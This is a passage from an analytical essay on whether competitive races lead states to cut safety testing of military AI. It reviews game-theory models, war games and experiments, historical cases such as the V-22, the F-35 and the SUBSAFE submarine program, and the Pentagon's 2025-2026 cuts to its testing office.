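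In the GovAI model, safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one set of calculations, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can as long as each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above that the laggard holds back, and above about 20 percent the leader waits too. Research that reduced the risk of an attempt from 18 to 16 percent could make a disaster more likely overall, because the laggard would then deploy. A large enough reduction still helps, and small reductions are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states would have deployed anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they reduce the danger substantially.

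Another GovAI paper, *The IAEA Solution*, describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but whether it can hold depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, bring most of these cases into one model. Two states each choose either to pause or to race to superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both race when they fear a rival's victory more than catastrophe, and both pause when they fear catastrophe enough. Two other situations fall between these: a trust game, and one in which a careful leader faces a laggard that races. All four appear as the numbers in the worked example change, which suggests that they come from the basic structure of the problem.

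Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. They conclude that self-interest can favor a pause if catastrophe is bad enough, but their model does not establish whether leaders in Washington or Beijing think it is that bad. Two RAND publications also treat cooperation as dependent on conditions. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma and allows for different beliefs about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks which accumulate and fall on everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

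### Does safety cost speed?

The race to the bottom assumes that a side which skips precautions moves faster or fields something stronger. The worked example assumed a large effect, with cutting corners raising a side's chance of winning from 50 percent to 80. If it raised the chance only to 60 percent, taking care would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even with a rival's win worth just 0.3. Between about 62 and 68 percent, the outcome would depend on what each side expected the other to do. The prisoner's dilemma returns only above 68 percent.

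Scharre's claim that reliable systems are an advantage in the long run implies that safety work puts a military at little disadvantage overall. Testing takes time, but it also finds faults that would take longer to fix once a system is in service, and commanders may refuse to use a system they don't trust. He could be right about a logistics program that a military will run for twenty years, but he is less likely to be right about a hacking tool that works only until the other side repairs the flaw it exploits. The race to the bottom should therefore be strongest where a capability is useful for a short time and being first matters most, so researchers should look for evidence of it there.

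A 2023 essay in TIME listed other factors that change the payoffs, including how much one party's precautions protect everyone and whether coming second is a small loss or a major disaster. It compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because someone else, Bob, might otherwise do so more clumsily. That person wrongly assumes that Bob is certain to sprint and that their own sprint is harmless.

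The models also differ in whom a disaster harms. Most assume that it ruins everyone, which fits an uncontrolled superintelligence or an accidental nuclear war, but a faulty drone mainly harms the military that bought it. The prisoner's dilemma remains even if a disaster harms only the side that caused it, although one might expect governments to be more careful in that case. In the worked example, if the other side still gets 0.3 after a disaster, cutting corners remains the better choice, by 0.70 to 0.64 against a careful rival and by 0.55 to 0.44 against a careless one. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that their main results hold when the harm is private, although a state then no longer has a reason to rush to prevent a rival's accident.

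Perhaps the least realistic feature of the worked example is that it happens only once. Armies field one system after another, and Scharre's "adoption competition" has no fixed end. Repetition helps keep both sides careful, because each can threaten to cut corners if the other does. With a rival's win worth 0.3, mutual care can last if each round has at least a 35 percent chance of being followed by another and neither a victory nor an accident ends the rivalry. But the threat works only if each side can see whether the other has been careful, and testing is much easier to hide than a missile. The threat also fails if one side believes that a single breakthrough, such as AGI, will decide the contest permanently.

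### Games and experiments with people

Real decision-makers may not behave like the players in a model, and there is little direct evidence of how people act in such a race. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without seeing the others' choices, and it may keep its own moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, including how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be.

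The companies usually ended up racing each other, and the facilitators describe them as "emphasising safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". Companies tended to side with their own governments. In many races, the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination, but agreements to slow down were hard to reach. Governments usually had to impose these agreements, which often involved deception.

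The pattern resembles the one Scharre fears, but it is weak evidence. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and helped write the paper, and who had filled out record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Players came mostly from circles already interested in AI risk, and five sessions took place at effective altruism conferences, where worry about AI is common. The paper does not count how often companies neglected safety, and there was no version of the game without competitors for comparison. At most, the sessions show that informed people find the race to the bottom a natural way to play.

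RAND's exercises have a different purpose. In those described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants face an AI crisis in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. This design is better suited to showing how American officials would respond to a rival's progress than to showing whether two rivals would cut testing.

An experiment with money at stake and fixed rules matches the models more closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each company chose either Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round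 had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players each got half. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People facing a 90 percent maximum risk chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and people who liked risk in a separate test were no more likely to choose it. The prize helps explain the first failure, because even a tiny lead won all of it, which made a good deal of corner-cutting rational. In a typical nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who never did would win all 100 points, with only a 10 percent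 chance of a setback even in the riskiest group.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Players who had just seen their opponent choose Unsafe had roughly double the odds of choosing it themselves. This supports the idea that beliefs about a rival drive corner-cutting, but the evidence is tentative because the researchers found the pattern after their planned tests had failed.

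The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). However, among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent played Safe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again. Earlier tournament experiments reviewed in the paper do suggest that people often gamble more when their chance of winning is low.

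The experiment also leaves out two parts of Scharre's mechanism. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody could endanger anyone else. Every player also had a rival, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. Testing both parts would require one group that played alone and another in which both players lost their points if either had an accident.

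### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could reduce the danger, while most of these writers think speed adds to it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, she says she thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. In her view, this uncertainty drives the security dilemma. Her precedent is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that the period before AGI would be shorter if development were faster and open enough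 for rivals to follow.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. She describes it as "cognitive infrastructure", a system that could forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect its economy. Governments could run separate systems with shared methods for testing their assumptions. If the forecasts agreed even partly, leaders would be less likely to enter a war by accident because they misread a signal.

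She concedes that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may end up at a disadvantage. She also grants that AI systems could reinforce a government's mistaken assumptions, or make errors that build up over a chain of decisions. She answers that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation, so they could open up in small, verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware.

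Much of this is an argument for openness, which does not require speed. The editors of the collection ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely. There is good reason to think it would, because a developer that expects to win within a year has more to lose by revealing its methods than one that expects a long contest. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that companies and countries cut corners because of the pace of competition. He and Kreps also disagree about timing. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to right, the uncertain period is already short, and accelerating would gain little and leave less time for testing.

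Kreps's proposal also conflicts with the finding about information. The signs of progress she wants rivals to see, such as test scores and the scale of training, mostly show capability. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing each other's capabilities increases the risk of an accident, because close rivals discover that they are close. By contrast, knowing that a rival tests its systems properly allows both sides to stay careful in the worked example when a rival's win is worth 0.7. Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that begin in misunderstanding, and Armstrong and colleagues with accidents caused by haste, so both could be right. Publishing capabilities could make such wars less likely and such accidents more likely.

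The arrival of AGI may also be more dangerous than Kreps allows. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that a government might attack merely because it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. A faster race would bring that moment sooner and leave governments less time to reassure each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turns into war. Running the Intelligence Rising sessions left the facilitators more worried about direct military conflict.

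Part of Kreps's argument holds up. Secrecy does harm of its own, and slowing down would not remove that harm. If neither side can tell whether the other tests its systems, both could still end up cutting corners, even in a slow race. To prevent that, governments would need to show each other how they test. They could do this at any speed, and Scharre had already asked Washington to do it in 2021.

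## Historical cases: military programs that cut testing

A model can show when a government would gain by neglecting safety, but not whether militaries actually do so. For evidence that they do, Scharre relies mainly on two American aircraft, the V-22 Osprey and the F-35 fighter, and on the general record of military accidents. Official investigations confirm most of what he writes about the aircraft, with some corrections, but they attribute the pressure to cut testing to domestic budgets and deadlines rather than to a foreign rival.

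### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its two large rotors forward and flies like an airplane. Four V-22s crashed during development, killing 30 people. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre writes that schedule pressure led the program to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazard called vortex ring state, which later caused an April 2000 crash that killed 19 Marines. A rotor can enter this state when an aircraft descends steeply at low forward speed, so that air rises toward the rotor about as fast as the rotor pushes it down. The rotor loses lift, and adding power makes the loss worse.

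Scharre took the figures from press accounts of a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The review, *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), describes the 103 as test conditions for the aircraft's flying qualities in general, including those for vortex ring state. The program cut them to 49 to save money and recover lost time, then flew 33 of those. The 16 it skipped would have tested a heavily loaded aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 knots. The V-22 that crashed at Marana, Arizona, was flying at about 40 knots with 19 Marines aboard.

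In 2001, the Pentagon's Panel to Review the V-22 Program described what the shortened testing had missed. Before the crash, test pilots tried ten descents at low speed, none faster than about 1,700 feet per minute, and the Navy's aviation command then chose not to explore further. In tests after the crash, pilots entered full vortex ring state seven times while descending at 2,600 to 3,900 feet per minute, and the aircraft seemed to give less warning than most helicopters do. Unlike most helicopters, the V-22 has rotors at the ends of its wings, so one can lose lift while the other keeps it, and the aircraft then rolls over. A 1995 safety record had rated a loss of rotor lift as potentially catastrophic but remote. It did not mention rolling, and it listed training as the only safeguard.

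It is harder to say whether full testing would have saved the 19 Marines. The pilot was descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute, and the manual warned against exceeding 800 at such a low speed. A Marine Corps source told Lewis, a reporter for FlightGlobal, that these conditions were "outside the flight envelope of any aircraft". But the manual put the warning under the wrong heading and did not explain vortex ring state. A Navy evaluation quoted by GAO attributed the thin warnings to incomplete testing of fast descents. The Pentagon's chief of operational testing added that the services had historically not examined this danger area in other helicopters either. So the program was partly following custom, but the custom was not safe for this new kind of aircraft. Scharre's claim that shortcuts in testing appear to have been "a factor" is about right.

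The other three crashes fit his argument less well. In 1991 a V-22 crashed because its sensors were wired wrongly, and the crew survived. In 1992 an oil leak started an engine fire that killed seven people, some of them contractors. In December 2000 a hydraulic line failed, and a software flaw made the failure unrecoverable. That crash brought the year's deaths to 23, a figure given at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Laboratory tests and flights had missed the software flaw for more than four years. More testing might have caught it, but it could have gone unnoticed even if managers had skipped no tests.

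### How a slow program rushes

Scharre argues that the Pentagon could field AI too soon despite its reputation for taking decades to buy things, because a program can move slowly through most of its stages and still rush the one that matters for safety. His example is the F-35, which took 25 years to go from conception in 1993 to its first operational deployment but, he writes, went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called that decision "acquisition malpractice", as reported in Breaking Defense's *F-35 Production Move Was ‘Acquisition Malpractice’* (2012).

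Scharre repeats Kendall's imprecise chronology. The F-35 first flew in late 2006, and the Pentagon approved low-rate production in April 2007, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lightning II*. The corrected dates do little to defend the Pentagon, though, because GAO calculated in *Joint Strike Fighter* (2007) that by the production decision only one aircraft would have flown and the program would have completed less than 1 percent of its tests. In a later report, GAO warned that the Pentagon might buy 360 aircraft, for an estimated $57 billion, before development flight testing ended.

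The F-35 program rushed its testing partly because it was running late. Late drawings and parts shortages held up the first aircraft, but the program kept 2013 as its date for finishing development, which left less time for flight testing. The V-22's flight tests had similarly fallen behind as soon as they began in 1997, and managers dropped some of them to catch up. Scharre claims only that a slow bureaucracy doesn't protect against poor testing. The audits support the stronger claim that delays can lead to poor testing, because testing comes late in a program, and if the end date is fixed, every earlier delay leaves less time for it.

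Managers also underestimated how much testing they needed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kendall said the department had made "optimistic predictions" that its design tools and simulations were good enough that it did not have to worry about tests revealing problems. V-22 program officials had also proposed using simulators to reduce the number of flights, but the simulator did not reproduce the loss of control that killed the Marines.

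The F-35 program was rushed, but it is not an example of the accidents Scharre fears. In 2007, GAO worried that if tests revealed a fault, the Pentagon would have to spend money and time modifying aircraft it had already bought.

### Living with accidents

Scharre also uses the death figures given earlier to argue that militaries tolerate accidents, which he calls "business as usual". Accidents accounted for nearly a third of American military deaths from 2006 to 2020. Even in Iraq and Afghanistan, the shares were 19 and 16 percent.

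These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Accidents make up a larger share of deaths when fewer people die in combat, even if the forces are no more careless. The figures also don't separate accidents caused by poorly tested equipment from other accidents. To show that the military is unusually tolerant of accidents, Scharre would need to compare service members with civilians of the same age doing similarly dangerous work.

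The later history of the Osprey is better evidence of tolerance. Moldafsky (2026) reported in *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to two House subcommittees, that the Marine Corps had about 8.6 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2015 to 2022, and 13.9 in 2023 and 2024. The Air Force's rate rose from 50.6 to 88.7. Those increases are based on only 18 accidents, and the definition includes expensive damage as well as deaths. But the services knew of many hazards they had not dealt with. Excluding risks common to all military aviation, 28 of the program's formal risk assessments were unresolved in June 2025, with a median age of about nine years. Before a crash off Japan killed eight people in November 2023, the program office had not told the services what earlier assessments had found about the gearbox that drives the rotors.

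Scharre thinks organizations that want a system to succeed may distort their own view of the risk, rather than simply weigh the danger and accept it. He points out that the Pentagon did not know in advance that 30 people would die while the V-22 was being developed. He also notes that scholars have blamed such distortion in part for the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, and he cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's book on the decision to launch.

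Most game-theory models of racing assume that each side knows how much risk it is taking. But an organization that persuades itself that a danger is remote, or that a simulator has already covered it, may cut corners while believing it is being careful. In the previous section's example, a government that thought skipping tests added only a little risk would skip them even against a rival it did not much fear. Rivals' promises to be careful would also be less reliable, since a government could break one without noticing.

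### Budgets, not rivals

This pressure came from domestic budget fights, not from another country. In April 1989, a month after the V-22's first flight, the secretary of defense judged it unaffordable and stopped requesting development money. Congress kept the program alive, but its managers had reason to fear another attempt to end it. The panel found that Pentagon testing had "evolved over the years to become largely a report card" for possible cuts or cancellation. GAO described the same incentive across weapons programs, where managers put off difficult tests and were slow to share bad results because a program could lose its funding over a failed test. The V-22's program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing as much testing as possible.

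The deadly cuts also came when the United States had no close military rival. The panel justified the V-22 partly by arguing that confrontations between major powers seemed less likely than fights with terrorists or mid-sized nations. The F-35 case is similar. In *The Pentagon’s Top Weapons Buyer Wrote This Headline*, TIME commented on Kendall's speech that "there was no threat warranting such a rush".

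Scharre writes that without competition, militaries may manage to field safe AI more or less satisfactorily. The two aircraft programs he cites are evidence against this, because both cut testing or postponed it until after production had begun, even though neither had a rival to beat. They show that programs reduce or delay testing under pressure, but not whether rivalry creates the same kind of pressure.

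A manager who drops tests to meet a budget deadline will probably also drop them if a general says that China is about to field the same weapon. But a rival can also loosen budgets. The V-22 program had no financial reserve and too few spare parts, and the panel wanted money moved from production to further development. A program that Congress considers vital against China would get money for extra test aircraft more easily, and its managers might have less to fear from a failed test. Neither aircraft's history shows whether the added urgency or the added money matters more.

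Scharre takes his examples of rivalry from companies. He suggests that competition "may have played a role" in accidents with self-driving cars and airliner automation, and cites reporting that Boeing rushed the 737 Max to keep up with Airbus. The Boeing case fits his argument about rivalry better than the V-22 does, because Boeing was responding to a competitor. But a company can lose a sale within months, while a military in peacetime may go decades without learning whether its equipment is better than its rival's.

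### Submarines in the Cold War

The Cold War offers better cases, since both sides feared falling behind for more than forty years. Two of the clearest candidates are Soviet programs. In October 1960 an R-16 intercontinental missile exploded on its launch pad while crews were repairing it with its tanks full. The explosion killed scores of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who had been pressing the crews to launch. In July 1961 the reactor of K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles, lost its coolant at sea. The submarine had no backup cooling system, and eight men died within weeks of being exposed to radiation while improvising one. Soviet leaders had hurried both programs to catch up with the United States, but even in these cases the motives were mixed, because officials also liked to have achievements ready for political anniversaries.

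The American submarine force went through the same rivalry and eventually tightened its standards. Scharre mentions it in a footnote as an exception to the military's tolerance of accidents. On April 10, 1963, the USS Thresher, then the most advanced American submarine, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The Navy does not know exactly why, but the *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony by the officer in charge of the safety program's technical requirements, gives its reconstruction. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that this not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 bad joints may have gone to sea. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the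 engine room, and that spray then shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice probably blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

Less than two months later, the Navy created a safety program called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out or allow a submarine to recover from flooding. Workers must document that they met each requirement, and the Navy will not certify a submarine without that evidence, however good the work was. Only a separate engineering authority can waive a technical requirement, not the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and a third office carries out audits. The V-22 program, by contrast, requested 21 waivers before its operational tests, and the Navy let those tests go ahead with known deficiencies.

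Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. As of Sullivan's testimony it had lost one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Better designs and the end of wartime operations may explain part of the improvement, and Sullivan was not a neutral witness, since he was an admiral who helped run the program. But he also acknowledged its failures, including a mid-1980s review that found complacency and a habit of treating standards as goals. The Navy attributed these problems to past success, not Soviet competition.

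The submarine Scorpion is the closest American case to what Scharre describes. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1999) quotes the Navy as saying that "urgent operational commitments" sometimes led it to defer parts of the safety work so that submarines could return to sea sooner. The Navy restricted those submarines to shallower depths in the meantime, and did not expect to certify Scorpion fully until 1974. The EBSCO encyclopedia entry *Scorpion Disappearance (ship)* says the Navy drastically reduced the submarine's 1967 overhaul to get it back to sea. Scorpion sank the next year with 99 men aboard. Urgent commitments at sea in the 1960s usually had something to do with the Soviet Union, although the Navy's phrase does not mention it.

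The records are good evidence that the Navy postponed safety work to keep submarines at sea, but not that the delay sank Scorpion or caused any deaths. A former officer of the submarine criticized the original article for trading "heavily in speculation", writing in Proceedings (1998), the journal that had first published it. Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the causes the evidence points to, and NAVSEA, the command that runs the program, states that Scorpion sank for unknown reasons.

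The US Navy also had a better submarine safety record than its Soviet and Russian counterpart. According to TIME's *Lessons From Tragedy*, fewer than half as many Americans died on Thresher and Scorpion as Russians died in submarines, even excluding the 2000 loss of the Kursk. Those are totals rather than rates, but Scharre also reports a much higher accident rate for the Soviet and Russian force. Both navies were in the same contest, so the contest alone cannot explain the difference. The Soviet Union may have taken bigger risks because it was behind, as a lagging state does in some versions of the 2022 GovAI model. Another possible explanation is that the US Navy had a separate authority that could hold back a submarine, and had suffered a loss terrible enough to make everyone accept that authority.

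SUBSAFE would be hard to copy for AI because engineers have no written standard for what a neural network has learned, as inspectors do for a pipe joint. But safety reviewers can be independent whatever the technology. A military could take the power to waive an AI test away from the manager whose schedule the test threatens, even while competing with China.

### Choosing the cases

Scharre chose the V-22 and the F-35 because something went wrong with them. He does not count programs that cut testing and had no accident, programs that tested thoroughly and crashed anyway, or programs that faced a strong rival and kept to their test plans. Without those, nobody can work out how often rushing leads to accidents. Cox (2018) similarly warns that any compilation of accidents, including his own in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, will "skew perception", and asks readers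 to set his against several thousand safe patrols.

The V-22 is a counterexample to the claim that military caution or slow procurement will keep unready systems out of service. SUBSAFE likewise refutes the claim that a military in a serious rivalry cannot raise its safety standards. The evidence that military programs cut testing also extends beyond two aircraft. By 2001, GAO had reviewed many weapons programs and called late or incomplete testing "widespread and systemic".

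The effect of rivalry is much less certain. To measure it, a researcher could compare programs of similar size and difficulty in one military, some with a close foreign competitor and some without, by how much of their planned testing they completed. A researcher could also follow a single program before and after news of a rival's advance, to see whether its managers dropped tests or Congress paid for more. Scharre offers neither comparison. A memo in which a manager gave a rival's progress as the reason for skipping a test would be better evidence than another crash report.

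## What the Pentagon has done about testing since 2025

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed testing among the obstacles to military AI, and gave a race with America's adversaries as a reason to remove them. Scharre had no such statement to cite in 2021, when he warned that belief in a race would lead militaries to test less. But a speech may change little, so Scharre's prediction holds only if the Pentagon has also tested less, and has done so because of the race.

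### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued the strategy on January 9 as a six-page memorandum from Hegseth to senior leaders. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also used the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre had asked officials to drop.

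Hegseth did not define "imperfect alignment". He used the phrase right after a sentence about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant offices that have not yet agreed with one another. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment in national security, takes him to mean AI systems that do not reliably pursue their users' objectives. If that reading is right, he knowingly accepted the risk that Scharre fears.

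In the memorandum, Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers", including test and evaluation, certification, contracting and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. The latest commercial models must be ready for use within 30 days of their public release, and meeting this deadline is to be a main criterion in deciding which models to buy. Hegseth ordered measures of how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for the mission, but he did not order any measure of how often it fails. If commanders leave AI out of their exercises, the funding for those exercises may be reviewed.

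He did not order anyone to stop testing. One of his seven priority projects is meant to "discover, test, and scale" new ways of fighting with AI, and another is meant to improve simulations. The board also cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. Checks that exist only as Pentagon policy are at greater risk, because an official in a hurry can now ask the board to remove them.

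President Trump added to the pressure on June 5, 2026, with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Jordan Kane, a former adviser to Congress, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute describe the memorandum in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a War on the Rocks article (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). It made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of the policy's four pillars, and called for standard testing methods. But it did not assign the work to an office or direct money to it, and it repeated the demand for new models within about a month.

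### Cuts to the testing office

The largest measurable change, seven months before the strategy, was to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in trials. The military services run most of the tests, and DOT&E judges whether they are adequate and what the results mean. Its director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, not to the managers whose programs are being tested.

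On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff at once. The table, from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) with totals added, shows the office's authorized civilian positions.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
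| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources give different figures for the office's size before the cuts. A defense official put it at 94 staff, including 82 civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). A letter to Hegseth from members of the two armed services committees (Senator Warren's office, 2026) put it at 126 positions, citing GAO's briefing slides. Depending on the count, the office lost 63 to 76 percent of its civilians. The letter also puts the budget cut at almost 80 percent.

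By January 2026, the month Hegseth called testing a blocker, the office had regained about a quarter of the positions it had lost. Cyber assessment, probably the part of the office closest to AI, was almost back to its old size, while land warfare had 5 of its 19 positions.

The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Before the cuts, it had about three programs for each civilian position. Based on the shorter list, it had nearly six per position in June 2025 and just under four in January 2026. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some of it. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

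Staff who had inherited their colleagues' work told GAO that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Warren and her colleagues present this as GAO's own conclusion, but GAO was reporting the staff's opinion. The staff are well placed to know, though they also have an interest in a bigger office.

They also worried that the services might use a fast-track purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some tests. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programs on that route, according to the letter.

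The Responsible AI Office, which deals most directly with AI, has shrunk too. Kane and Chaudhry report that it began to build clearer testing processes in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a buyout program and a return-to-office rule. In its defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for AI, but by mid-August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. According to the legal think tank LawAI, another section of the act requires a steering committee to report to Congress by January 31, 2027, on a policy for evaluating advanced AI.

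These figures show a large loss of oversight, but they count staff and programs, not tests. The services could be running as many tests as before with fewer people checking them. Some AI testing certainly continues. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes flight-testing collaborative combat aircraft, the autonomous planes meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

Some approval steps have not become quicker. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which none reported getting a network security approval in under six months. That approval covers whether software endangers the network that hosts it, not whether the software gives right answers. Kane and Chaudhry would speed it up while keeping an independent check on accuracy. The strategy lists both kinds of check as blockers.

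### AI in use, and the record of accidents

The Pentagon has deployed AI widely since 2025. GenAI.mil, its service for commercial models, reached 1.5 million users in about six months, according to Nichols's *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry report that in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, Central Command had Anthropic's model Claude, working within the Maven targeting system, draw up and rank about 1,000 targets. In June the department announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and offer commanders target options in seconds. The Pentagon says these agents do not choose or strike targets themselves, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

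Some of this had been tested. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps had compared Maven with human analysts, and as of 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for the analysts. So the Pentagon relied heavily on a system that had done worse than people in the last test with public results. Maven may have improved since, and those results concern object recognition, not the language model that ranked targets in 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct.

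There is even less evidence on the language models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns only that commercial models used in targeting support "may not have been tested and evaluated sufficiently". Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon relies on the vendors' own benchmarks. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models.

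No public evidence yet links a death to an AI system that the Pentagon rushed into service. An American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children, but Kane and Chaudhry, who are critics of the department, think the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a discrete AI error. Awesome Capital's *As Pentagon Races to Deploy AI* (2026), a blog's repost of a press article, describes two failures from 2025, both in trials, which are the right place to find faults. Thirty drone boats made by Anduril stopped in the water during a Navy event, and a mechanical fault in the company's counter-drone system started a 22-acre fire.

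This is only slightly reassuring. A crew can see when a missile misses, but when a model picks the wrong building, the explosion looks like any other, and the mistake is recorded as a success unless someone checks the target afterward. With so little checking, the record would likely be clean whether the systems were working well or badly.

### Was the race the reason?

Several explanations for the cuts at DOT&E do not involve a race. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He put the savings at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The Pentagon acknowledged to Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's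 cost-cutting team, took part in the review. The whole Pentagon was trying to cut staff at the time. DOT&E also oversees ships, missiles and vehicles as well as software, so it would be an unlikely target for someone concerned with AI.

Saving money does not explain the size of the cut, however. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department wanted to reduce its workforce by 5 to 8 percent, but DOT&E lost about two-thirds of its civilian positions. The $300 million is about 0.03 percent of the 2026 defense budget, which was rising fast. By May 2026 the Pentagon had still not given Congress an analysis justifying the reorganization. Hegseth also wanted speed. His memo complained that the functions he was cutting affected the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems". But he could have wanted speed because he disliked bureaucracy, and an administration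 that was not thinking about China might well have made the same cut.

The race explains the AI rules of 2026 much better, because Hegseth gave it as his reason. There is also evidence of real concern behind it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, the New York Times reported that Chinese autonomous drones in a military parade "set off alarm bells" in the Pentagon, which concluded that it was behind. A former senior officer who had worked on AI for combat told Defense One (2026) that "the pace and the urgency" of deployment might be why the department had no system for monitoring the effects of AI on its users. That is the most direct link between haste and a missing safeguard, though it is one person's guess, and the quotation does not mention a rival.

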